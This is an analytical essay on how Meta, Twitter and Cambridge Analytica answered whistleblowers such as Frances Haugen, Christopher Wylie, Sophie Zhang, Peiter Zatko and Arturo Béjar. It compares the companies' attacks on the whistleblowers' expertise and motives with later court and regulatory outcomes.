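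The dispute over hate speech shows how a statement can be accurate and still give the wrong impression. Meta said it found about 97 per cent of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. An internal document from March 2021 estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech on Facebook. These figures can both be true. If users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40, having found 39 of them itself, it has found 97.5 per cent of what it removed but left 960 posts up. Someone who heard only the first figure could easily think Facebook removed nearly all hate speech. The judge nevertheless dismissed these claims, partly because the shareholders had not said who wrote the internal document or whether it covered the whole site.

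The claims about prominent users held up better where evidence came from outside Haugen's files. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, reported in October 2021 that Meta had not been "fully forthcoming" about its special treatment of these users' accounts. The judge relied partly on that report when she let two statements stand.

The shareholders were most successful with their claims about Instagram. Mosseri had said that research found both positive and negative effects, and that they were "quite small". Meta's lawyers accused the shareholders of cherry-picking documents, much as Clegg had accused the *Journal*, but the judge found enough internal research on harm to make Mosseri's statement potentially misleading. Meta may still win this point at trial. The research it published does show both positive and negative effects, and the argument will probably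 be about whether they are small.

Courthouse News reported that Meta would have to face the claims about teenagers. In December 2025 the shareholders asked the judge to let them sue on behalf of all affected investors, according to MLex's *Shareholders push to certify class in Meta securities case* (2025). No jury has yet decided whether Meta deceived the shareholders.

Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed its products to addict children and had lied about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled for up to $17 billion over ten years, and Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the states will receive about 30 per cent of the money only if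 YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay a matching sum.

A company can have good reasons to settle a case it expects to win, so Meta's $17 billion payment is not necessarily an admission of wrongdoing. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that very unlikely, but $17 billion is about 1.2 per cent of that sum, so even a small chance of a very large loss could justify settling. The payment is also spread over ten years and equals about 8 per cent of Meta's revenue for 2025. In May, Meta settled a smaller case, brought by a Kentucky school district, before trial (Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026)).

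The states' case was not entirely independent of Haugen either. Their investigation followed the *Journal*'s reports, and the eight attorneys general who led it included all five to whom she had given documents. But once the trial began, the states did not have to rely on her, because they could question Meta's executives and former staff under oath. Mosseri had started to testify when the parties settled.

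One of their witnesses was Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta. According to Ortutay and Chan, Béjar testified that the company consistently put profit before safety and designed its products around how often and how long people used them. He pointed out that Meta earns nothing from people who put its products down. His testimony is close to Haugen's most sweeping claim, and he had the seniority that Pietsch said she lacked. Like Haugen, he was interpreting the company's reasons, so his evidence is strongest on what its designers measured.

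In a separate case, a New Mexico jury found in September 2026 that Facebook had deceived people about privacy and content moderation. A judge set the penalty at $25 billion in October, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. The case mainly concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that harvested data from about 87 million profiles, so it has little to do with Haugen's files. The verdict does make it more believable that the company misled the public on other subjects. The size of the penalty is a poor guide to how serious the deception was, because on some counts the jury found 2.1 million violations, accepting the state's argument that Facebook had deceived everyone in New Mexico.

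The two New Mexico verdicts and the Los Angeles finding on failure to warn considerably support Haugen's charge that Facebook misled the public, especially about children. Her allegation that it "consistently" chose profit over safety is still unproven. No jury had to decide how Meta usually resolved conflicts between the two, and Bickert's examples of lost revenue and engagement still count against the allegation. Since 2021, Meta has also added separate accounts with stronger protections for teenagers, though critics, including some former employees, call such features window dressing.

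### What the attacks of 2021 would have predicted

Courts and juries have given the most support to the allegations about children and Instagram, a subject Haugen had never worked on, as she repeatedly told senators. Her claims about ranking, on which she had spent most of her career, have less support. The shareholders' claims about the algorithm failed, and the experiments gave little support to her preferred remedy. These results are closer to the reverse of what the challenge to her expertise would have led one to expect.

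Haugen was mostly passing on other people's research about Instagram, so her own expertise mattered little there. It mattered more when she predicted what would happen if Facebook changed its feed, but even experts find it hard to make accurate predictions about millions of people.

The partisan claim has slightly more support, because her allegations about divisive posts, which were closer to party politics than those about teenagers, have proved harder to confirm. But her politics do not explain the difference. The shareholders' claims about the algorithm failed because they relied on old quotations and gave too little detail about where they came from, and a Republican whistleblower with the same files would have had the same trouble. Republicans and Democrats also pursued Meta together over children, in a coalition that included Tennessee, Florida and California. Someone who dismissed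 everything Haugen said because she gave money to Democrats would have been wrong about the allegation that mattered most to these states.

The claim that Omidyar was behind her is even less useful for predicting which of her allegations would hold up, because his organisations supported her whole campaign.

Facebook's objections to Haugen's evidence were a better guide to whether her claims would hold up than the attacks on her motives. The charge that she had chosen documents selectively implied that her broad claims about how the company usually behaved would be harder to establish than her claims about particular findings, and they have been. Raychoudhury's points about sample size and causation, which did not depend on who had copied the slides, were also right, and they explain why the slides could not settle how much harm Instagram did.

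The court results are limited evidence about her claims overall, because few of the claims have reached a court and those few are not a random sample. State lawyers concentrated on children, where consumer protection law gave them a good chance of winning. Nobody has put the effects of the 2018 ranking change before a jury. Her claims about ranking may have done worse partly because they are harder to turn into a lawsuit.

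## How companies answered technology whistleblowers before Haugen

In 2018 Christopher Wylie revealed how Cambridge Analytica, where he had once worked, obtained Facebook users' personal data. Cambridge Analytica attacked his credibility from the start. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, accused Facebook of neglecting harm on its platform a year before Haugen did, after the company dismissed her. Facebook said almost nothing in public about Zhang herself, although it could have used its record of her poor performance against her.

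### Christopher Wylie and Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica sold advertising aimed at particular kinds of voters to political campaigns, including Donald Trump's in 2016. Wylie said the firm had improperly acquired data on about 50 million Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz that Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, ran on Facebook in 2014. People who took the quiz let Kogan's company, Global Science Research, collect information about them and their friends.

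In a press release on 19 March 2018, Cambridge Analytica (2018) called its accuser a former contractor who was "misrepresenting himself and the company". It also answered the allegation, saying that it had hired Kogan's company in good faith, had deleted the data on learning that Kogan's company had not followed data protection rules, and had not used the data for Trump.

Wylie testified to a parliamentary committee eight days later, and the company then said much more about him in a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Chris Wylie had no direct knowledge of company's work since 2014*. The company said he had been a part-time contractor for less than a year and had "no direct knowledge of the company's work or practices" after July 2014. It added that he had been trying to set up a rival firm and that it had obtained "restraining undertakings" to stop him misusing its intellectual property.

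The point about dates challenges Wylie's expertise. The point about the rival firm attacks his motives, but it isn't quite a claim that someone else was backing him, because the rival was his own company. The complaint about intellectual property resembles a claim about an employee's personnel record, except that Wylie had resigned.

Readers can now check much of this. BuzzFeed News' *The Cambridge Analytica Whistleblower Wanted His New Company To Work With Trump* draws on emails and business documents from Wylie's new firm, Eunoia. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, reported to Parliament after examining 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents.

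| What Cambridge Analytica said | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Wylie left in July 2014 | Wylie told Parliament he gave notice that month |
| He was there for less than a year | He joined its parent group, SCL, in June 2013, before the Cambridge Analytica name existed |
| He tried to set up a rival firm | BuzzFeed News' documents confirm it |
| It deleted the Facebook data | The ICO found what appeared to be samples of Kogan's data among the material it recovered |
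| It did not work on the Brexit referendum | The ICO agreed, apart from some early enquiries |

The company was mostly right about Wylie, but his departure date mattered less than it suggested. The company said it received the Facebook data in 2014, and Wylie was there for the first half of that year. In *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie*, he answered a different objection, that he had managed the project with Kogan's company and was therefore responsible for it, by saying that the chief executive, Alexander Nix, had signed the contract. The objection itself implies that Wylie had inside knowledge of the project.

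His departure was a better reason to doubt what he said about the 2016 election, which took place two years after he left. The ICO confirmed that the firm had obtained Facebook data from Kogan and had bought large amounts of commercial data, mostly about American voters, to combine with it. But it also found that the firm built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and that some of its staff worried about what their leaders were telling the public about its influence. The account of how the firm got the data has therefore held up better than the claim, which its own executives helped spread, that it had a uniquely powerful way of swaying voters. The challenge to his expertise was a fairly good guide to which claims would last, unlike the challenge to Haugen's.

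The claim about the rival firm damaged Wylie more than his supporters might have expected. According to BuzzFeed News, Eunoia held a database of more than 50 million Facebook profiles, from the same source that Wylie later exposed. Two of his associates met Corey Lewandowski, Trump's future campaign manager, in the spring of 2015 to discuss targeting voters. Wylie did not attend, but one source said he knew about the meeting. He had written in late 2013 that he wanted to make his planned company very profitable first and do good afterwards, because "evil pays more". His lawyer told BuzzFeed News that Eunoia had "no data or assets", which may have been true by 2018 but was not in 2014.

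Wylie told the committee that he had done no work with the data and had deleted it in 2015, and BuzzFeed News found no sign that Eunoia had used it. He had also told NBC that Cambridge Analytica met Lewandowski in 2015, without mentioning that Eunoia's people had met him too. That omission is a good reason to ask what else he left out, particularly about his own part in events, but it gives little reason to doubt that the data changed hands. The company's best attack on Wylie's character also supported part of his allegation, because Eunoia's copy is further evidence that Kogan's company was passing the data around. The ICO later found signs of this as well.

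Cambridge Analytica closed on 2 May 2018. In its final press release, the company blamed media coverage for driving away its customers and cited a report it had commissioned from Julian Malins, a senior barrister, who concluded that the allegations about its political work were not "borne out by the facts" (Cambridge Analytica, 2018). Malins said he had full access to staff and documents, and that employees were amazed by the coverage. Some of them probably were, since it did exaggerate the company's powers. But the company had hired Malins, and he finished his report within weeks.

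Official investigators reached harsher conclusions. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced its finding that the firm had used deceptive practices to harvest personal information. The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in ‘deceptive practices’ with Facebook data mining* reports that the commissioners voted 5–0. In Britain, the ICO successfully prosecuted the firm's affiliate SCL Elections for ignoring an enforcement notice, and Nix was banned from being a company director for seven years.

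### Facebook's response to Wylie

Facebook had its own reasons to dislike Wylie's story, because Kogan had collected the data through its platform. In *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, its deputy general counsel, Grewal (2018), called the claim that this was a data breach "completely false", because nobody had hacked anything and "everyone involved gave their consent". He had a point about hacking, but he was wrong about consent, because the quiz also collected data about friends who had never signed up to it.

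*Why Facebook Suspended the Accounts of the Cambridge Analytica Whistleblower* (Meyer, 2018) reported that Facebook then suspended Wylie's personal accounts. This looked like punishment for talking to the press, though Facebook may have been applying one rule to everyone who had held the data, since it suspended Cambridge Analytica and SCL at about the same time. The timing is harder to defend because, according to BuzzFeed News, Facebook had addressed the misuse of the data in late 2015 but suspended the accounts only after learning that several news organisations were preparing stories.

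Facebook did not hold to Grewal's line for long. Within about a week, Zuckerberg had apologised and the company had done the same in full-page newspaper advertisements. Zuckerberg wrote that if Facebook could not protect people's data, "then we don't deserve to serve you". Katie Harbath, the former public policy director, thought the company had given up this habit of apologising by the time it answered Haugen.

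### George Soros and the backer claim

In 2018, Facebook's critics faced a claim about who was backing them. According to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, Facebook had employed Definers, a public relations firm, and later confirmed that one of its executives had hired such a firm to attack George Soros, a donor to liberal causes. The site describes the firm's talking points as antisemitic. Soros is Jewish, and conspiracy theorists often portray him as secretly controlling political movements he has funded.

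Facebook had itself been the target of similar reasoning only months before. In May 2018 it began working with the Atlantic Council, a think tank, to fight disinformation during elections. The Daily Caller, a conservative site, described the council as "George Soros-linked". The link was a donation of between $10,000 and $24,999 from part of Soros's foundation network. By July other blogs were claiming that Facebook had hired Soros to remove posts supporting Trump. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction found no evidence for this.

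The donation was real but far too small to show that Soros controlled the council, let alone Facebook. Omidyar's connection with Haugen was much closer.

### Sophie Zhang and Facebook's priorities

Zhang joined Facebook in January 2018 to work on fake engagement, such as likes and comments from accounts that do not belong to real people. Most of it was commercial spam. In her spare time she looked for political uses of fake accounts and found them in Honduras, Azerbaijan, India, Brazil and elsewhere. She alleged that Facebook agreed these networks were bad but took months to remove them, or did not act at all, because no one outside the company was complaining.

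The company dismissed her in September 2020. On her last day she posted a long memo on its internal forum, and BuzzFeed News published parts of it against her wishes. She first chose to go public the following April, when she gave *The Guardian* what Columbia Journalism Review's *A tale of two Facebook leaks* calls a trove of documents.

Facebook could not claim that Zhang lacked direct knowledge, because she had found the networks herself and had briefed Guy Rosen, the vice president of integrity, about Honduras. She told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that Facebook took nine months to start investigating the Honduran network and eleven and a half to remove it (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

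Facebook's first replies disputed the importance of what Zhang had described. Rosen wrote on Twitter that she had described "fake likes", which Facebook removed routinely but did not count among its most urgent threats, according to Gadgets 360, an Indian technology site. A spokesperson told the site that Facebook had removed more than 100 networks for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for groups of accounts that work together to mislead people about who runs them. By May 2021 it had removed more than 150. The company told Ortutay of the Associated Press that it "fundamentally" disagreed with Zhang's account of its priorities, but it did not dispute her facts.

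Rosen's description fits some of what Zhang found, including an attempt to influence an election in Delhi with fake likes, but it does not fit what happened in Honduras. More than a year before her memo, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy announced in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras* (Gleicher, 2019) that the company had removed 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages that promoted the Honduran president. Many of the Pages used false names and stock photographs to pass as ordinary people. Gleicher linked some of the activity to people who managed social media for the Honduran government, much as Zhang later did.

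Azerbaijan is another awkward case for Rosen. On 8 October 2020, about a month after Zhang left, Facebook announced that it had removed 589 Facebook accounts, 7,665 Pages and 437 Instagram accounts, and linked them to the ruling party's youth organisation. Facebook's report attributes the discovery to an internal investigation of "suspected fake engagement activity", which was the work of Zhang's team, but the entry does not mention her. Zhang had warned the company about a year earlier, according to Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021). The network accounted for 96 per cent of the 7,947 Pages that Facebook (2020) removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour that month. Pages are easy to create, so this does not prove that the network did much harm, but listing the removal among its successes made it hard for Facebook to call the network trivial.

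Zhang's complaint was that Facebook was slow to remove the networks she reported, and the totals of 100 and 150 networks do not show how quickly it removed those. The later total presumably included the networks in Honduras and Azerbaijan. Zhang compared Facebook's reply to that of a spouse who, when asked whether they did the dishes yesterday, says that they always prioritise clean dishes.

Facebook had a reasonable argument about priorities. It had a limited number of trained investigators, and work on Honduras took them away from other work. Zhang told Ortutay that she believed this for a while, since even a rich company cannot hire and train people overnight. She changed her mind because she thought a company that was truly short of investigators would have tried harder to keep the ones it had, including her. That is a fair inference about how highly Facebook valued the work, but it doesn't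 show that Honduras should have come ahead of the investigators' other work. Outsiders would need to see the list of competing cases to judge that.

Zhang's testimony contains other signs that she was not simply trying to damage the company. When the committee's chairman suggested that Facebook might have left the fake accounts up because they increased activity on the site, she disagreed. She said they were a "minuscule fraction" of that activity and doubted that the idea had crossed anyone's mind. She guessed that Facebook had hesitated partly because the culprit was a president. She also said that suspected pro-Boris Johnson bots she had investigated turned out to be real Britons pretending to be bots as a joke, a story she would have had good reason to leave out if she wanted attention for her work on fake accounts.

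Facebook used none of the five replies in its statements to Gadgets 360 and Ortutay. The spokesperson came closest by saying that specialised teams do this work "as their full-time remit", which may have hinted that Zhang was an amateur. Otherwise the company argued about how important her findings were. Its response is the clearest example here of a technology company publicly answering a whistleblower without attacking her.

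Facebook deleted Zhang's memo from its internal forum within hours and restored it the following week, after an outcry among employees. Zhang had also put a copy on her own website, behind a password that she gave only to Facebook staff. According to Fox Business' *Facebook whistleblower turned down $64G severance package*, she refused the company's request to take it down, and her hosting service then closed the whole site, allegedly after Facebook complained. The company may have had a legitimate interest in protecting internal information, but closing the site made it harder for employees to judge her claims.

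### Her performance record

Most of what the public knows about Zhang's poor performance comes from Zhang. When Ortutay asked Zhang why Facebook had fired her, she said "I was underperforming" and that her bosses had at first supported her political work but gradually lost patience. She told the British committee that around the start of 2020 Facebook had ordered her to stop the political work and concentrate on her assigned job, or lose it.

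A personnel record like this can be accurate and relevant. Facebook had hired Zhang to fight spam, which includes scams that cost people money. An employer is entitled to expect employees to do the work they are paid for, even if they have found something more important. Her record also contradicts what some of her supporters have said. The Conversationalist (2021) wrote that Zhang blew the whistle on Facebook and that its "response was to fire her". She had long complained inside the company, but she wrote the memo because Facebook had already dismissed her.

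Zhang's record has much less bearing on whether her allegations were true. She did badly at her assigned work because she was spending time on finding political networks, so her ratings are weak evidence of how good she was at finding them. Facebook's own announcements about Honduras and Azerbaijan are far better evidence of that. A record matters more when it concerns the same skill as the allegation. If an employer dismissed an engineer for repeatedly misreading test results, and she then claimed that the results showed a dangerous fault, a listener should want someone else to check the tests.

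Zhang's conduct gives little support to the idea that she spoke out because of a grudge over her dismissal. She told the interviewer in Popovich's *I tried doing everything I could within the system* (2021) that when Facebook fired her, she offered to stay on unpaid through the coming elections. She also turned down a $64,000 severance package that would have restricted what she could say. Someone with a grudge might refuse the money, but it is hard to see why they would offer to work unpaid.

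Whether an employee's ratings fell before or after they began to complain usually matters, because an employer that had no concerns until the complaint may have invented them. The timing is little help in Zhang's case. She began finding political networks within about six months of joining, so there was hardly any earlier period to compare, and the work that lowered her ratings also led to her complaints.

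Facebook may have had several reasons for its restraint about Zhang's record. Employers often avoid discussing former employees for legal reasons. Zhang had also described the dispute herself, so Facebook would have gained little by revealing it. She told Popovich that another reason was that companies like to accuse whistleblowers of lying, and her documents made that impossible. This explains why Facebook did not call her a liar, but not why it didn't question her motives, which it could have done whatever the documents contained. She said that Facebook employees commonly assumed whistleblowers wanted attention or had an agenda. She answered that she was an introvert who would rather stay at home with her cats.

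The simplest explanation may be that Facebook was under less pressure, since a company has less reason to discredit someone few lawmakers are listening to. The Conversationalist pointed out that the Senate never gave Zhang a hearing of her own, and that prominent television programmes ignored her until people complained about how differently they had treated Haugen.

### Why famous cases can mislead

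Whistleblower cases tend to become famous when the allegation is dramatic, the evidence is good or the company behaves badly. An employer that investigates a complaint and fixes the problem rarely makes the news, and neither does one that shows an employee that a complaint was mistaken. Well-known cases therefore probably include a higher share of personal attacks, and of whistleblowers who were right, than is usual at technology companies.

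It will also leave out the companies that were best at keeping employees quiet. If an employee signs a severance agreement and never speaks, nobody outside learns what the allegation was or whether it was true. Zhang could easily have been such an employee. She wrote her memo for colleagues and did not want BuzzFeed News to publish it. If the memo had stayed inside the company and she had taken the $64,000, the public would have known that Facebook removed the Azerbaijani network but not that the removal took a year.

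## How companies answered technology whistleblowers after Haugen

After 2021, several people who had held more senior jobs than Haugen accused technology companies of wrongdoing. Peiter Zatko had run security at Twitter, Sarah Wynn-Williams had been a policy director at Facebook, and Arturo Béjar had been an engineering director there. Twitter said it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance, and Meta said the same of Wynn-Williams. Béjar had left voluntarily, and Meta's lawyers questioned how much he knew.

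### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, hired Zatko in 2020 after teenage hackers took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk, according to Michigan Public (2022). Twitter dismissed him in January 2022. In a complaint made public that August, he accused its leaders of covering up security failures and letting too many employees see users' private data. He also said that at least one employee might be working for a foreign intelligence service.

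In a statement carried by Good Morning America, a Twitter spokesperson said that the company had dismissed its head of security for "ineffective leadership and poor performance". The spokesperson also called his account a "false narrative" and complained of its "opportunistic timing". His role made it hard for Twitter to question his expertise, and The Daily Dot reported that other security specialists defended him.

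Zatko says that Twitter dismissed him because he tried to warn the board. He says he warned the board's risk committee in January 2022, the month he lost his job, so the order of events is weak evidence of who is right. Criticism of his work put in writing in 2021 would have helped Twitter's case. But even a poor manager can notice that too many people have access to private data, and an outside expert could check whether they did by examining Twitter's systems.

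The objection to the timing had more basis. Musk had agreed to buy Twitter but was trying to back out, arguing that the company had understated how many of its users were fake. A trial was due to start on 17 October. Zatko's complaint accused Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, of misleading the public about the company's efforts to remove spam, an accusation that was useful to Musk's case.

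Zatko's testimony to the Senate in September was much less useful to Musk. Fortune (2022) reported that, because Zatko's job had been security, he could offer no direct evidence that Twitter had falsified its user numbers. Ann Lipton, a law professor at Tulane University, called the testimony "good for Twitter and bad for Musk". If Zatko had timed his complaint to help Musk, he would probably have tried harder to support Musk's main argument. He may instead have thought that his complaint would get more attention while Twitter was in the news.

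### Sarah Wynn-Williams

Unlike Zhang, Wynn-Williams signed a severance agreement that limited what she could say about Facebook, where she was director of global public policy until the company dismissed her in 2017. Meta says she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She alleges that the company also would reimburse her for more than $300,000 in business expenses only if she signed.

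In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams published a memoir, *Careless People*, which accuses Zuckerberg and other executives of cruelty and of courting Chinese officials. That April she told a Senate hearing that executives had repeatedly undermined American national security to build an $18 billion business in China. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" (Fortune, 2025).

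In a statement to CNN, carried by KVIA, a Meta spokesperson also said the company had dismissed Wynn-Williams for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and that she had since "been paid by anti-Facebook activists". In NBC News' *Ex-Facebook worker claims she was fired after she reported sexual harassment*, Elliot Schrage, one of her former supervisors, said her failings included indecision and not hiring enough people for her team.

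Schrage's complaints, even if fair, have little bearing on whether Facebook courted Chinese officials. The more relevant part of Meta's statement is its claim that a 2017 investigation found Wynn-Williams had made "misleading and unfounded" allegations of harassment. Much of her memoir depends on her word, so a history of false accusations would be a good reason to doubt it. But the investigation was of Meta's own executives, and Wynn-Williams alleges that the company dismissed her before she could hand over all her evidence. A finding by an independent investigator who had seen that evidence would be far more persuasive.

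The claim about activists is hard to assess because Meta named neither the activists nor the sums. Wynn-Williams's publicist, Bill Burton, had also advised Haugen, but this does not show that he or his clients had bought Wynn-Williams's opinions. She also had an ordinary commercial reason to speak, since she was selling a book. Meta made that point too, saying that whistleblower status protects communications to the government and not "disgruntled activists trying to sell books". The distinction has some basis in law, but Wynn-Williams had also communicated with the government, by testifying to the Senate and filing a complaint with the SEC.

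Meta then took Sarah Wynn-Williams to arbitration, a private alternative to court, under the agreement she had signed. The arbitrator issued an interim order that stopped her from promoting her book or disparaging the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was seeking $50,000 for each breach. In June 2026 she sued to overturn the order, and her lawyers, Selendy Gay, called the arbitration retaliatory in *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026). According to a letter from Senator Grassley, she also accused Meta of sending someone to watch her at a literary festival in Wales, where she says she sat on a panel without speaking.

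Meta says it is enforcing terms she agreed to (The Next Web, 2026). A court could accept that argument even if everything in the book were true. The order also makes the personal attacks harder to judge, because Meta can tell reporters that she was a toxic employee while she risks a large bill for answering. At a federal court hearing on the order in August 2026, Meta cited the $780,000 as evidence that she had accepted arbitration. She had been paid not to criticise Meta, which is also relevant to the question of who pays her.

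### Attaullah Baig

Attaullah Baig worked on security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, from 2021 until April 2025, after similar jobs at PayPal and Capital One. In a lawsuit that September, he alleged that Meta had ignored his warnings about serious flaws. According to Schneier's *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security*, the suit claims that hackers took over about 100,000 WhatsApp accounts a day in 2022, and that by 2024 up to 400,000 users a day were losing access to their accounts.

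WhatsApp called this "a familiar playbook" in which an employee dismissed for poor performance "goes public with distorted claims". Bloomberg Law's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* attributes the statement to Carl Woog of WhatsApp. SecurityWeek found the same words in a post by Andy Stone, the spokesman who had pointed out during Haugen's testimony that she did not work on child safety.

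Some dismissed employees make things up, but people dismissed for raising real problems would also go public afterwards. The sequence Woog described is about as likely in either case, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion of Baig. It would help to know how his managers rated him before he first complained. CyberScoop reports that Meta gave him a verbal warning on 22 November 2024 and dismissed him less than five months later, citing poor performance.

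WhatsApp also disputed Baig's rank. He called himself its head of security, but another spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that he was a "level 1 software engineering manager" with several directors above him. Baig's lawyer then produced emails in which Meta employees called him head of security. Both descriptions may be accurate, since an important job can have a low grade. His grade might have limited what he knew about executives' decisions, but it would have had little effect on his ability to count hacked accounts.

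Baig sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Hendrix (2025) notes in *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* that the alleged violations include a failure to disclose security problems. WhatsApp told Bloomberg Law that the Labor Department had dismissed an earlier complaint from him. The dismissal counts somewhat against his retaliation claim, but a ruling about why he lost his job would not establish how secure WhatsApp is.

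### The virtual-reality researchers

In 2025, six current and former Meta employees alleged in complaints to Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission that the company had deleted or altered research findings about children who used its virtual-reality headsets. The findings were that children, some aged ten or younger, were exposed to grooming, sexual harassment and violence. Whistleblower Aid, the charity that had represented Haugen, also represented the six employees (Whistleblower Aid, 2025). Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September.

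Meta could not plausibly say that these whistleblowers had only read about the subject in colleagues' papers. Sattizahn had been a researcher there for six years. Bloomberg Government's *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025) quotes him telling senators that Meta "consistently chooses profit over safety", almost exactly what Haugen had said. Stone replied, according to the Reuters reporter Godoy, that the claims came from "selectively leaked internal documents" chosen to create a false impression. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, said that the researchers had "stitched together" a few examples, and that Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13.

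This time Meta supported the charge of selectivity with a number. It had approved "nearly 180" studies related to its virtual-reality division on subjects "including youth safety and well-being", according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. The figure shows that research continued, but not how many of the studies concerned children or what happened to their findings. Facebook had answered Zhang similarly, by citing the number of networks it had removed.

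The lack of a blanket ban doesn't refute the researchers' claims either. Their lawyers describe a 2023 message in which a Meta lawyer told a researcher to avoid collecting data that showed children using the headsets, "due to regulatory concerns". Even one such instruction would show that the company discouraged some research, but not how often it did.

Publishing all of Meta's research would not fully settle the matter, because the central complaint is that some research was never done. NBC News' *Former Meta employees say they saw child abuse in VR* reported Savage as saying that she had wanted to measure how common the harms were, but "Meta would not allow me to conduct this research". Savage (2025) rejected the charge of a false narrative in her written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025)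 called Meta's replies "dishonest, at best" and said they followed a public-relations playbook he had often seen the company use. Woog had also accused Baig of following a playbook, but neither accusation helps a reader decide what happened.

Two of the researchers who had stayed anonymous, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, revealed their names in July 2026 after losing their jobs. Their lawyers' letter, which Grassley forwarded to Meta, says that both had excellent performance reviews and that each was the only person on his team to be dismissed at the time. Meta told DeFriez that it had eliminated his role in a reorganisation. The letter also says that Meta had tried to learn their identities, including by asking Sattizahn about them during cross-examination in New Mexico in February.

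The men's own lawyers made these allegations. If the lawyers are right about the reviews, Meta would have had trouble saying that it dismissed either man for poor performance, but it could cite a reorganisation without criticising them. To test that explanation, Grassley could ask who else lost a job in the reorganisation and who does the two men's work now.

### Arturo Béjar in court

Béjar led work on safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015. He returned as a consultant on Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021, after strangers had sent his 14-year-old daughter requests for sex on the app. He testified to the Senate in 2023 and at four trials against Meta in 2026. The Irish Times (2026) described him as a "go-to whistleblower witness" for states and injury lawyers suing the company.

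Béjar's testimony supports some of what Haugen could only infer. She had suspected that Zuckerberg refused to change the ranking formula in April 2020 because staff bonuses depended on a measure of engagement. Béjar told the federal jury in Oakland that reviews and pay for people who worked on Meta's main products depended mostly on how many users there were and how long they stayed (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). This makes her theory more plausible but doesn't show why Zuckerberg made that decision.

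Haugen had guessed that Instagram's managers had little reason to look for under-age users. Béjar said there were "no goals, no metrics" for finding them, although his own research had found tens of thousands. Béjar, who had dealt with Zuckerberg dozens of times, also contradicted Zuckerberg's 2021 note to employees. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) quotes him calling the note's denial that Meta puts profit before safety "not an accurate statement".

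Meta's lawyers took a different approach to him at each trial:

| Trial | What Meta's lawyers raised | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, February | Why he was "lingering" on "disgusting" videos during tests of Instagram | His character, or the quality of his tests |
| Los Angeles, March | He had averaged three hours a week as a consultant and knew little about later safety work | His direct knowledge |
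| Tennessee, July | His reasons for becoming a whistleblower | His motives |
| Oakland, August | Whether he had "solved" any of the safety problems he worked on | Whether solutions existed |

The question to Béjar about lingering on videos sounds like an insult, and Hughes (2026), in *Meta assails former executive at New Mexico trial*, describes it as an attempt to discredit him. It could also have been a reasonable question about his method. Béjar says Instagram tracks what people interact with and shows them more of it. If he paused on unpleasant videos, he may have caused some of the recommendations he was testing. A good test would compare accounts that paused on such videos with accounts that scrolled past.

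In Los Angeles, Meta made a stronger challenge to Béjar's expertise than Pietsch had made to Haugen's. *Meta Knew About Addiction Issues and Misled Parents, Whistleblowers Testify in Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the lawyers argued he could not know what resources Meta had devoted to safety after 2015. Three hours a week is roughly 150 hours a year, which is not much time to learn how a large company sets its priorities. But he had some direct knowledge of Instagram, because he had helped oversee a survey of more than 200,000 of its users in 2021. His evidence about the survey's findings therefore deserves more weight than his view of the whole company's budget.

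In Tennessee, a Meta lawyer asked Arturo Bejar a series of questions about his motives that Swift (2026) calls aggressive in *Former Meta executive wraps crucial testimony in Tennessee addictive design trial*. Meta also asked a former researcher about her connections with Bejar, according to MLex's *Meta questions former researcher's ties to Tennessee’s ‘star’ witness Arturo Bejar*. Questions about such connections help jurors judge whether witnesses who tell the same story reached it separately.

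Lawyers also ask such questions of witnesses who are not whistleblowers. The Verge's *FTC’s expert witness has an ‘axe to grind,’ Meta charges* reports that in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta, the company's lawyer accused an expert witness, Hemphill, of having made up his mind years earlier. The questioning in Tennessee is therefore weaker evidence of a special hostility to whistleblowers than a press statement would be.

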